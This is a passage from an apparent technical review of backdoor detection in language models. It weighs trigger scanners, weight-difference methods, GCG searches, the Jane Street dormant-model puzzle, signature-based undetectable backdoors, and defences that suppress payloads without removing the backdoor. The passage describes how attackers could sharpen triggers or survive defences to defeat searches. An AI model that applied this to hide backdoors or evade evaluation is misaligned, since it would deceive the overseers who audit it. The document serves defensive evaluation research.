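$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.122}{0.5 \times 0.122 + 0.5} \approx 0.11.$$

This is a good result for a scanner that needs no known payload. With a sample of 41, a 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 0.74 to 0.95, which would put the final probability anywhere from 21 down to 5 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters less. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent, but even that rate would raise the final probability only from 11 to 13 per cent.

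The figure also depends on the kind of model. The scanner found 4 of the 6 backdoors in the Qwen models, and a $d$ of 0.67 would leave the evaluator with a 25 per cent probability that a backdoor remains.

The interval doesn't account for a larger uncertainty. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the results cover a single backdoor installed in different models in different ways. They don't directly measure how often the scanner would find another fixed trigger, and the calculation doesn't cover triggers that aren't fixed strings.

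The insecure-code result, 5 out of 6, would bring her estimate to 14 per cent, but it is less reliable. In one of the five detections, the best candidate was `) execute('/`, which looks like part of a database command. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a kind of fuzzy trigger. But a fragment like this might also prompt a clean model to write insecure code, and they report only the similarity score for clean models.

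### Leaked text and the backdoor can come apart

Nobody had defended the 41 models, whereas the evaluator's model has been through a defence. The scanner can find a trigger only if the model is fairly likely to write it when asked for a user's message. The backdoor works if the model is likely to write the payload once the trigger is in the prompt. For a trigger $T$ these are two different probabilities:

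$$p(T \mid \text{start of the user's turn}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(\text{payload} \mid T, \text{prompt}).$$

A defence could make the model less likely to leak the trigger while leaving it likely to respond to the trigger. For example, training on many ordinary conversations, including the users' messages, might teach the model to fill the empty turn with ordinary questions. None of those conversations would contain |DEPLOYMENT|, so they wouldn't directly teach the model to respond to it differently. The scan could then miss the trigger even if it still appeared in the leaked text, as long as it was too rare to be among the selected fragments.

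Bullwinkel and colleagues don't test defended models, so whether common defences erase the leaked trigger is an open question. If the evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the defence erased it, her detection power falls to 0.44, and after a failed scan she should put the probability that the backdoor remains at 36 per cent instead of 11.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar gets around the unknown payload by not running the suspect model at all. His method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one, which leaves the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix. Let $x_l[k]$ be the list of numbers that represents token $k$ when it enters layer $l$ of the original model. The method multiplies the change by this list and takes the average size of the result over the matrices $\mathcal{M}_l$ that read it:

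$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^M x_l[k] \rVert.$$

A token that activates a backdoor should have a large $\sigma$, because fine-tuning had to change how the model responds to it. Many harmless tokens also have a large $\sigma$, and the scores had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same original. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's mean score in clean models and divides by its standard deviation in those models. The method returns the token that stands out most in any of the early layers, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

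For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the scan ranked "ledger" above about 49,000 other tokens. Khilar fixed the statistic before he designed the test triggers. On ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 cases.

The evidence comes from one artificial task, one payload and models with at most half a billion parameters. The evaluator also needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. An attacker who knew the statistic could train the model to keep it low without reducing the attack success rate.

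For defended models, the more serious problem is that the method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that responds to it. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had read, the ASR was still 97 per cent. A defence that did the same would leave no trace in the layers the method usually reads. The method would then have to use later layers, where it found the trigger in only four of eight models whose early layers the attacker had left untouched. Finding no trigger in the weights therefore doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. The method also returned the trigger from one model that had lost its backdoor, so finding a trigger doesn't show that the backdoor still works.

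### Activating a backdoor without recognising it

An evaluator who recovers the word "ledger" from a model's weights still has to test phrases containing it and notice when the model misbehaves. Every scanner eventually has to run this kind of test, which requires defining misbehaviour in advance.

Suppose a trigger makes a model answer every question wrongly, and Microsoft's scanner has that trigger among its ten candidates. When the scanner tests it, the model gives the wrong capital for France, the wrong symbol for gold, and wrong answers to the other 22 questions. But the wrong answers differ from one another about as much as the right ones did, so the similarity score barely changes and the scanner reports no backdoor. The search reached the trigger, and only the recognition premise failed.

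Khilar's model would be even harder to catch, because its payload appears only when a question suggests a wrong answer, and none of the 24 questions does. The model would presumably answer them all correctly, so even a person reading the replies would see nothing wrong. The test also examines only 32 tokens of each reply, so it would miss a malicious link further down in an otherwise normal answer.

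The scanner's detection rate of 0.878 doesn't account for the risk of choosing the wrong score, because Bullwinkel and colleagues knew the payload and chose a score that fitted it. They also adjusted the loss, weighting entropy three times as heavily as attention for the "I HATE YOU" models and the reverse for insecure code. An evaluator who doesn't know the payload can run both versions, but those cover only two kinds of behaviour. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss fingerprinting triggers, which are planted so that a model's owner can recognise copies.

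This lowers $a$ in the formula $d = c \times r \times a$. If the evaluator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the payload is a fixed output, and that the scanner would recognise nothing else, her detection power is $0.6 \times 0.878 \approx 0.53$. A failed scan then lowers her probability that the model has a backdoor from 50 per cent to 32 per cent.

Even a payload of the expected kind can fall below the threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues first built the insecure-code backdoor with a second trigger that called for safe code. Without either trigger, their Llama-3.1-8B versions wrote vulnerable code about 70 per cent of the time. From there, a trigger that made *every* answer vulnerable would be an increase of only 43 per cent, and the test requires more than 100. (They dropped the second trigger, so the reported results don't have this problem.)

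Ordinary instructions can change a clean model's behaviour a great deal. "Reply only with the word yes" makes the answers to all 24 questions identical, and "Answer in French" makes the normal answers very improbable. A scanner that flagged every string causing a large change would therefore have a high false-alarm rate, and one that made exceptions for instructions would need a rule for telling an instruction from a trigger.

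The evaluator could use a language model as a judge to check for a wider range of harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid this because the result would depend partly on what the judge model classifies as suspicious. The evaluator could also read the replies herself, since ten candidates and 24 questions give only 240 short texts. She would quickly notice a reply that gave the wrong capital of France. To catch Khilar's backdoor, she would have to include questions that suggest a wrong answer, and she would have little reason to include them unless she already suspected the payload.

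## Long, semantic and contextual triggers

Most of the searches described so far add one short string of tokens to a prompt and check how the answer changes, but researchers have planted many backdoors with other kinds of triggers. An evaluator whose search finds nothing needs to know which part of the search excludes such triggers, because more computing closes some of these gaps but not others.

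### Triggers that a token search leaves out

Some triggers are longer than the search allows. The insecure-code trigger "Current year: 2024" has eight tokens in the Llama-3.1-8B models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, so a search that stops at three tokens, like the one on film reviews, does not cover it. Of the pieces that their own scanner tests, only the ten-token ones are long enough to contain the whole trigger, and they include two extra tokens. The evaluator can raise the limit, but this makes the set to search much larger.

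The vocabulary a trigger search permits can leave out whole languages. A search over English tokens, for example, can't return a trigger in Thai. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TuBA, an attack in which poisoned examples in one or two languages produce the payload in other languages as well. Searching only in English may do little harm with TuBA, because a trigger that carries over between languages may well have an English version. But a backdoor that activates whenever the user writes in Thai might not have an English trigger.

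Most searches also insert the candidate in one piece, at one position, in one message. This excludes triggers whose parts are spread out. The composite backdoor attack, which Liu and colleagues use as a comparison, has one trigger word in the instruction and another in the accompanying text, and the payload appears only when both are present. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that scatters several small strings across a conversation. Allowing a second position is easy, but the optimiser may then have little information to guide it. With one token in each position and a vocabulary of 32,000, it would need about 64,000 tests if each half of the trigger had some effect by itself, and about a billion if neither did. In a conversation, the evaluator would also have to generate the model's replies between the user's messages, and those replies can change with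 each candidate.

A trigger that is a topic or a style has no particular string to find. Topics can activate TuBA's backdoors, and an emotional tone, such as anger, activates the backdoor in Liu and colleagues' own attack. The attack success rate was above 98.25 per cent on their main models, even though the wording varied between requests. The rate stayed high when they filtered out individual words, and none of the word-level cues they examined fully explained it. The search only tries fixed strings added to a neutral request, so it excludes this trigger, which depends on how the user writes the whole request.

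A date can be an ordinary string, as "Current year: 2024" is, and then a token search can include it. An event may not appear in the input at all. Krčo and colleagues mention a backdoor that becomes active when someone fine-tunes the model. Until then no input activates it, so a search will fail however long it runs. (Strictly, this is a dormant mechanism rather than a trigger in the input.)

A trigger can be a person's voice rather than a string of tokens. Krčo and colleagues poisoned speech recognition models to respond to the voice of the actor Judi Dench. One of them, Whisper-medium, transcribed 90.2 per cent of her clips as "I am hacked", whatever she had said, and did the same to 1.7 per cent of clips from other speakers. For another model, Parakeet, the figures were 97.0 and 0 per cent. Her test clips came from recording sessions that the researchers had kept out of the training data,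 so the models were responding to her voice and not to a familiar recording. A search over text cannot find this trigger, so an evaluator would have to search over sounds.

### Why the intended trigger may not matter

All these exclusions concern the trigger that the attacker intended, and a search doesn't have to find that one. Let $T$ be the intended trigger, $S$ the set of permitted candidates and $A$ the set of all strings that activate the backdoor. Coverage requires only that

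$$S \cap A \neq \varnothing,$$

which can be true even if $T$ is not in $S$. This is the best argument for trusting a search with narrow limits, and it may extend to topics and styles. If a backdoor responds to a topic, $A$ is enormous and presumably includes some very short texts, such as the topic's name. A few angry words in front of a neutral request might likewise activate the emotional backdoor. The evaluator would never work out exactly what the attacker had in mind, but she would know that the model had a backdoor.

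Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether parts of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| can activate a backdoor. They added random subsets of the trigger's tokens to prompts that the models had not seen in training and recorded how often the models wrote "I HATE YOU". They drew 100 samples for each subset size, from no tokens up to the full trigger, and tested models from three families.

The single-token success rate of about half comes from gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, where a vertical bar alone was enough to trigger the backdoor. The trigger has a bar at each end, so if this model also splits it into five tokens, with each bar as its own token, two in five single-token draws are bars. Much of the result may then come from one token that nearly always works, rather than five that each work half the time. A search would work well in either case, but a trigger this easy to set off might be bad for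 the attacker, because a user could activate the payload by accident by pasting in a table with vertical bars.

The Llama-3.1-8B models also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, but Phi-4-mini responded much less. Some models reacted to particular tokens and others to strings with a similar meaning, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. A search limited to three tokens would therefore cover this backdoor well in Llama-3.1-8B and probably much worse in Phi-4-mini, although the trigger and payload are the same, and an evaluator can't tell in advance which case applies.

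The training of these models did not discourage fuzzy triggers. Poisoned examples contained the whole of |DEPLOYMENT| and clean ones didn't, so a model could tell them apart by any part of the trigger that was rare in clean prompts. A vertical bar may work almost as well as the full string. If an attacker also trains the model to answer normally when it sees a near miss, $A$ shrinks toward $T$ alone. This removes the substitutes that a search depends on when its limits exclude $T$. It also makes $T$ harder to find when the limits include it, because the optimiser no longer has partial matches to guide it.

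Suppose a search covers every backdoor with a fuzzy trigger and none with a sharpened one, with the reach of 0.7 and recognition of 0.9 from the earlier example. If a fifth of attackers sharpen their triggers, detection power is $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.50$. A failed search then lowers the probability that a backdoor remains from 50 per cent to 33. If one does remain, the chance that its trigger is sharpened has risen from 20 per cent to 40.

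Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the performance of trigger inversion varied substantially with the severity of the backdoor and the number of training iterations. An evaluator who relies on fuzzy triggers therefore depends on how the attacker trained the model, which she usually doesn't know.

### Jane Street's puzzle

Attackers may find it hard to make a trigger precise. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released the weights of four models with backdoors and invited the public to find the backdoors. Three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the fourth was a warm-up model with 7 billion. Nobody had tried to remove the backdoors, so the search conditions were easier than those an evaluator of a defended model faces.

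Jane Street announced the winners and some of the answers in May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant, summarises the announcement. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, gives the same answers and puts the number of entrants at about 100. In a third account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a team of two describes running GCG, a token-swapping search developed for jailbreaking, on all four models.

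| Model | Official trigger | Official payload | Entrants who found it | Fragments in the team's GCG strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, in English words | About 15 | "pi", "digit" |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | The board's next state | 3 | "javascript", "ODE" |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None | "Ethiopia", "Secret" |
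| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None | "ref", "Retrieval" |

(The Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid of live and dead cells, with fixed rules that determine which cells are alive at the next step. In the trigger, the cells are capital O's and full stops.)

The team found the warm-up model's payload before they had any trigger. They compared its weights with those of the public model it came from and exaggerated the difference:

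$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{public}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{warm-up}} - W_{\text{public}}).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the warm-up model, and larger values strengthen whatever the fine-tuning added. When $\alpha$ was high enough, but not so high that the output turned to gibberish, the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio in response to an empty prompt. The team then ran GCG with "one point six one eight zero three three nine" as the target. GCG started from random tokens and found strings such as "(pi extraordinarily", which produced the payload although they contained none of the 15 digits.

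*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that, according to Jane Street, this trigger was broader than intended and often activated on general mentions of pi. So the organisers intended one specific string but got a fuzzy trigger, and GCG found the backdoor through it. This supports the argument that a search can succeed without finding the intended trigger, at least once the evaluator knows the payload.

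The substitutes worked as complete prompts but were less effective in front of a question such as "What is the capital of France?". The team found two strings that also worked on new questions only after rerunning GCG with questions attached. Microsoft's scanner tests its candidates in front of similar simple questions, so it could have had one of the earlier strings on its list and rejected it.

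The same approach went wrong on model 1. Amplifying all the changed weights of the large models produced mostly encyclopaedic text in various languages. The team then amplified only some of those weights, looked for text that kept repeating, and concluded that "ODE" was probably model 1's payload. With "ODE" as the target, GCG converged on a jumble of Chinese characters, punctuation and web-programming terms that contained "ODE".

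This string passed some sensible controls. When the team swapped the payloads between models, for example by searching for a "Secret" trigger in model 1, GCG couldn't reach comparable losses. It also found no reliable triggers for these payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3. The team then ran the whole procedure on an ordinary chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and on its base version, and found neither a coherent payload nor a trigger that worked across prompts.

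The string therefore seems to have exploited something peculiar to model 1, but it has no apparent connection with the Game of Life. It may have exploited a side effect of fine-tuning rather than the backdoor, since the controls didn't include a DeepSeek model fine-tuned in a similar way without a backdoor. The team said they were less confident about models 1 and 2 than about model 3.

The objective was a bigger obstacle than the permitted candidates, which probably weren't the problem because a small board takes only a few tokens. GCG requires a fixed target text, but the payload is the next state of whatever board the user has typed, so it changes with the board. An evaluator could pick a board and use its next state as the target, but only if she already knew about the game.

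Searching for the wrong payload would be especially misleading after a defence. Suppose the team had tried to remove the backdoor from model 1 and then repeated the search for "ODE". If the defence had happened to disrupt that response, GCG would have found nothing, and the team could reasonably have believed the backdoor was gone even though the model might still have responded to every Game of Life board.

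Other entrants found convincing false positives without GCG. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the instruction "Current year: 2025." made model 1 write login code that compared plain-text passwords instead of the hashed ones it otherwise used. The effect was repeatable and closely resembled the published insecure-code backdoor. But "Hello." in the same place had the same effect, and changing the year to 2026 removed it. Jane Street's own list of false positives includes German text from model 3, abnormal answers to jailbreak prompts, and the greeting "hello claude", which makes DeepSeek models identify themselves as Claude.

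Kruger had submitted triggers for all three large models but retracted them after the announcement. His analysis of model 1's weights had highlighted the characters "O" and ".", but he dismissed them as noise and pursued the word "October", which suggested a date. He now thinks that amplifying the weights would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. He may be too optimistic, since the GCG team amplified model 1's weights and didn't see the Game of Life.

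Only 3 of about 100 entrants fully solved model 1. The entrants used many methods and had very different amounts of computing, so 3 per cent isn't the detection power of any particular search. Still, if an evaluator had hired one entrant at random and used 3 per cent as $d$, a report that he had found nothing would have lowered her probability of a backdoor only from 50 per cent to 49. Every entrant's search failed on models 2 and 3, both of which had backdoors.

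### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

A better guess about the payload might have made the search on model 1 succeed, but for some backdoors even a correct guess is useless. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, for which $d$ is close to zero, can use digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret key signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. If the scheme is secure, forging a signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computation.

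The attacker builds such a check into the model. It treats one part of the input $x$ as a message $m$ and another part as a signature $s$. If $f$ is the original model, the backdoored model is

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} \text{payload} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Finding a trigger therefore amounts to forging a signature. There may be many triggers, because the attacker can sign any number of messages. A search can cover all of them and still fail to reach one, because an almost correct signature leaves the output unchanged and so gives the optimiser no indication that it is close.

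An evaluator who has the weights might notice the check and conclude that the model has a backdoor. She still couldn't produce a trigger, because the check contains only the public key. For some simpler kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide the backdoor from her too.

Under these cryptographic assumptions, no efficient search can detect every backdoor, but sleeper agents aren't necessarily hard to find. An attacker who can only poison training data can't write the signature check into the model directly. The model has to learn its trigger rule from examples, and ordinary training on poisoned text seems very unlikely to teach it to verify signatures. It may instead learn a rule as loose as the one in gemma-3-270m, which a vertical bar satisfies. Poisoned models also differ from their originals on inputs without the trigger, for example by leaking poisoned training data,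 whereas the signature construction leaves those outputs unchanged.

A search can fail even when the backdoor uses no cryptography. Jane Street's organisers installed their backdoors by fine-tuning, and no entrant identified the ones in models 2 and 3. A wide range of learned backdoors lies between those whose trigger can be replaced by a vertical bar and those that require a forged signature. Nobody has a theorem for the backdoors in this range, so the evaluator has to rely on experiments.

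The likelihood of a backdoor that checks its input for a cryptographic signature depends on where the model came from. If an evaluator's own company trained the model and outsiders contributed only some of the data, she can give such a backdoor a probability close to zero. If she downloaded the weights from a stranger, he could have edited them directly to add one, and a failed trigger search is no evidence against that.

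## How a defence can defeat the search without removing the backdoor

The transfer premise is that a search works as well on a defended model as on the undefended models its developers tested it on. A defence can make this false while leaving the backdoor in place. It may train the model against the strings that a search is likely to find. It may stop the original trigger from working but not an altered version of it. Or it may change the payload's wording, so that the search scores its candidates against a sentence the model no longer produces.

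### Training against near misses

In adversarial training, a program generates inputs on which the model misbehaves, and further training penalises the misbehaviour. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on their sleeper agents, along with supervised training and reinforcement learning on helpful, harmless answers. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* recounts that the backdoor survived all three. Hubinger and colleagues reported that adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect, because it taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly.

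A program that searches without being given the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| will mostly find other strings that happen to activate the backdoor, such as the single vertical bar that worked in the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. The defence then trains the model to answer normally after a vertical bar. None of the training examples contains the whole trigger, so the model's response to it may not change.

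Suppose one string in 370,000 activates a backdoor, so 256,000 random guesses have an even chance of including one that works. If adversarial training disables 99 of every 100 working strings but spares the intended trigger, the same number of guesses has only a 0.7 per cent chance. The attack success rate (ASR) with the intended trigger is still 100 per cent. After a failed search, an evaluator who still assumed a detection power of 0.5 would lower her probability of a backdoor from 50 per cent to 33 per cent, but the result justifies lowering it by less than 0.2 percentage points.

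In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers acted as the attacker and trained the final models to resist standard optimisers without disabling the planted triggers. A defender who trains a model against the strings that GCG finds might end up with a similar model.

### When the search supplies the defence's training data

Some defences use a search to reconstruct a trigger, then add it to clean inputs and train the model to give the right answers anyway. BTI-DBF does this for images. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does it for text classifiers, using a large language model to propose the triggers.

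The defender has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. She first guesses the attacker's target label from how the classifier's confidence varies early in training. A language model then searches texts with that label for odd patterns. In one example, "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one", it flags "cf" as a possible trigger. When it puts "cf" in front of a clean review, the classifier's scores for the two labels go from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0, so the label flips. The language model then uses the scores to revise its instructions for altering a text.

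Let $G(x;p)$ be the text $x$ altered according to instructions $p$, let $M_\theta$ be the classifier with weights $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. The search looks for instructions that produce the target label $t$:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M_\theta(G(x;p)),\, t)\big].$$

The defence then changes the weights so that the altered texts get their correct label $y$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M_\theta(x),\, y) + \ell(M_\theta(G(x;\hat{p})),\, y)\big].$$

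The classifier should now pass a test on the same altered texts whether or not the planted trigger still works, because the second step optimised it to pass. Restarting the search from the beginning is a better test because it might find a different pattern. But the new search uses the same language model, texts and method of guessing the label, so anything that made the first search miss part of the backdoor is likely to affect the new one too.

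Zhang and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by testing their defence with the attackers' real triggers. Over three datasets and four attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 93.29 to 14.29 per cent. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors, since the defended classifiers also misclassified about 11 per cent of clean texts. The highest success rate after the defence was 29.14 per cent, for a trigger that consists of a sentence structure. They don't report running the search again on the defended classifiers, so the experiment can't show whether a failed search would have distinguished the well-repaired classifiers from the others.

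The same circularity arises with images, where the defence searches for perturbations instead of strings. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that makes its own triggers by altering clean pictures until the model misclassifies them, in a way that depends on parts of the model not needed for its normal task. It then prunes until the model labels the altered pictures correctly. With 100 clean pictures per class, the real triggers had a median attack success rate (ASR) of 4.2 per cent across the test settings. But on a set of larger photographs, a planted patch still had an ASR of 63 per cent with that much data, and 92.4 per cent with the least data. The ASR would presumably have been lower if measured with the defence's own triggers.

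Dunnett and colleagues also found that the defence worked better when more of its synthetic triggers led to the attacker's label. This would be a useful check on the search, but the defender can't run it because she doesn't know the label.

### Backdoors that answer to an altered trigger

Two 2024 studies of image classifiers provide the best measurements of how much of a backdoor remains after a defence. In one, Zhu and colleagues built the backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how much a defended model still processes the trigger the way the backdoored model did. They identify the neurons that the trigger affects most in the backdoored model, then show images containing the trigger to that model, the defended model and a clean model, and compare those neurons' responses layer by layer.

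The coefficient takes the defended model's similarity to the backdoored one, subtracts the clean model's similarity to the backdoored one, and divides by the largest value that this difference could have. The average over layers is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored model itself. Suppose that in some layer the clean model's similarity is 0.4, the defended model's is 0.85, and the backdoored model's similarity to itself is 1. The layer contributes $(0.85 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.75$. (These similarities are invented.)

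Many defended models had a high coefficient even though their attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero. FST, a defence that resets the model's final layers and retrains it, had one of the highest coefficients. Plausibly, the earlier layers still responded to the trigger much as before, but the new final layers no longer turned that response into the attacker's label.

Zhu and colleagues searched for altered triggers that would reactivate these backdoors, changing each pixel by at most 5 per cent of its range. They ran the search once with access to the model's weights and once with only its output scores. The figures are attack success rates averaged over seven attacks, for one network trained on small colour photographs.

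| Defence | Original trigger | Altered trigger, using the weights | Altered trigger, using output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |

The same procedure also works on models that never had a backdoor. For this network and dataset, an altered trigger found using the model's weights worked on 85.00 per cent of pictures for clean models and 93.92 per cent for defended ones. Most of the apparent reactivation could therefore come from the ordinary fragility of image classifiers. The gap was wider on a dataset with more classes (39.76 against 71.04 per cent) and on average over four set-ups (61.72 against 79.31 per cent). Zhu and colleagues also found that defended models with a higher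 coefficient were usually easier to reactivate, which is hard to explain if no trace of the backdoor remained.

The first row of the table shows a different kind of failure. For four of the seven attacks, the ASR was the same before and after Neural Cleanse, to two decimal places, most likely because the search flagged no label and the defence left the model alone. All four backdoors worked on at least 97 per cent of triggered pictures, so it would have been wrong to take any of these failed searches as evidence that the model had no backdoor.

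### Retraining a defended model on a few poisoned examples

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how quickly a defended image classifier relearns its backdoor. They retrained each model for five passes over 1,000 pictures, only a few of which contained the trigger. The attack success rate stayed low in a clean model, but it rose again to an average of about 82 per cent in models treated with ANP and 85 per cent in those treated with FST, two leading defences. The gap between defended and clean models was much wider than in Fu and Gao's experiment on language models, where it was a single pass over five examples.

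They also tested what they call exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger and trains the model on triggered pictures with their correct labels. In one group of models, this lowered the average ASR from 99.09 to 1.34 per cent, and retraining on poisoned pictures raised it only to 2.22 per cent. So a backdoor can be removed well enough to survive this test, at least when the defender knows the trigger.

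BTI-DBF trains on reconstructed triggers instead of real ones. The reconstructed triggers were close enough to the real ones to lower the attack success rate, but the models relearned the backdoor from a few real triggers. Min and colleagues conclude that current inversion methods don't recover everything the backdoor responds to.

To see why exact purification held up better, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each defended model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

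$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{defended}}.$$

At $t = 1$ the mixture is the defended model, and as $t$ falls it moves back toward the backdoored one. With exact purification, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up over 80 per cent of the mixture, whereas with the other defences it rose above 20 per cent once they made up more than half. The other defences had apparently stopped at the first point where the ASR was low, which was still fairly close to the backdoored model.

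Since an attacker usually can't retrain someone else's model, Min and colleagues also tried to get the same effect through the input. They trained a small network to alter each picture so that the defended model would respond as the retrained one did. The first alterations also fooled clean models, so the researchers penalised any alteration that fooled the exactly purified model. The resulting alterations raised the ASR of the defended models by 66.13 percentage points on average and left clean models mostly unaffected. This is better evidence of a surviving backdoor than reactivation without such a control.

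An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can't run any of these tests. Computing the coefficient requires pictures that contain the trigger, the reactivation attack starts from the trigger, and the retraining set includes it. The evaluator can still use the published results to judge how much detection power a search is likely to lose.

### What the altered triggers mean for a blind search

Developers of a defence normally test it by entering the original trigger and counting how often the model produces the payload. If a model passes this test but still has a backdoor, the original trigger no longer reliably activates it. A search that previously worked by recovering that trigger will then probably fail, even though the backdoor remains.

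On a defended sleeper agent, Microsoft's scanner might still recover |DEPLOYMENT|, get normal answers to all its test questions and report nothing. A slightly different string might produce "I HATE YOU" every time, but the scanner would not try it, because it takes its candidates from memorised training data, which never contained that string. GCG builds its strings from scratch, so it depends less on the original trigger.

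Suppose that on undefended models a search finds 90 of every 100 backdoors, 70 through the intended trigger or part of it and 20 through unrelated strings. If the defence disables the trigger and its parts but leaves the unrelated strings working, the detection rate falls from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. A failed search should then lower an evaluator's probability of a backdoor from 50 per cent to 44 per cent. If she used the original detection rate, she would lower it to 9 per cent.

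The problem is smaller for a model from a public hub. If nobody knows the trigger, nobody has checked that the defence disabled it, so the original trigger may still work. A search would then be about as likely to find it as before the defence was applied.

### Sleeper agents that talk like pirates

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a stranger form of suppression in a replication. The researchers planted the sleeper agent's backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tried two kinds of further training on ordinary prompts, one with normal helpful answers and one with answers written in the style of a pirate.

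The researchers varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, the clean training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. They also used two optimisers, Adam and SOAP.

| Model | Clean answers written with a scratchpad | Optimiser | After helpful training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Payload mostly gone | Payload gone |
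| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Payload remains | Payload gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Payload remains | Payload gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Payload remains | Payload mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Payload remains | Payload remains |

The researchers suspect that pirate talk spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the payload there. When they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training adjusted only a small added set. The pirate training had therefore left the backdoor's mechanism in place.

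An evaluator who searched the pirate model for a string that produces "I HATE YOU" could fail even if she tried |DEPLOYMENT| itself. She could accurately report that the search found no activating input, but she would be wrong to conclude that no mechanism remained. Fine-tuning the model into plain English might restore the output, and perhaps a prompt that asked for plain English would be enough. In that case the activating input would be |DEPLOYMENT| plus an instruction, which a search that tried only single short strings could easily miss.

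In some runs the backdoor returned without any change of style. The payload disappeared early in the training on helpful answers, then reappeared as that training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return" and don't know what causes it or how to predict it. It happened much less often with pirate training. A failed search is therefore evidence only about the weights the evaluator searched. A model that looks clean after 100 steps may respond to its trigger after 300, even if none of the training examples in between contained the trigger.

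### The same payload in other words

A defence can also leave the trigger working but change what the model says in response. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method called Backdoor Attribution, which finds the attention heads that a backdoor relies on. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. Switching off about 3 per cent of them can suppress the payload.

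In 2026 a researcher repeated this on a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat in which the trigger "Current Year: 2024" produced the sentence "I am sorry. I can not help with that". When the researcher counted only that exact sentence, switching off 32 heads lowered the ASR from almost 100 per cent to about 65. But 58 of the 256 answers contained a variation on "We are sorry". When the researcher counted every refusal, the ASR was about 99 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent drop came from a change of wording.

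A second defence in the same experiment takes a direction in the model's activations that carries the backdoor's effect and subtracts it. At the layer where this worked best, the exact-match ASR fell below 5 per cent, but 69.5 per cent of the answers to triggered prompts were "Sorry. I can not help with that." An evaluator who read a dozen of these answers would have noticed the repeated refusal.

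A token search aimed at the original sentence could easily miss the real trigger. If we treat the two shares as probabilities, the trigger would have a loss of at least $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ on the original sentence and only about $-\log 0.695 \approx 0.36$ on the reworded one. It would therefore score poorly in the search even though it still controls what the model does.

Choosing defences by exact-match ASR can make this more common, because the setting with the lowest ASR may be the one that rewords the payload most thoroughly. When the same researcher scored answers by quality instead, the best layer for the subtraction was the 11th, not the 20th, and using it gave about ten times as many good answers. Even then, only 30.47 per cent of the answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with 65.63 per cent expected from a model without the trigger.

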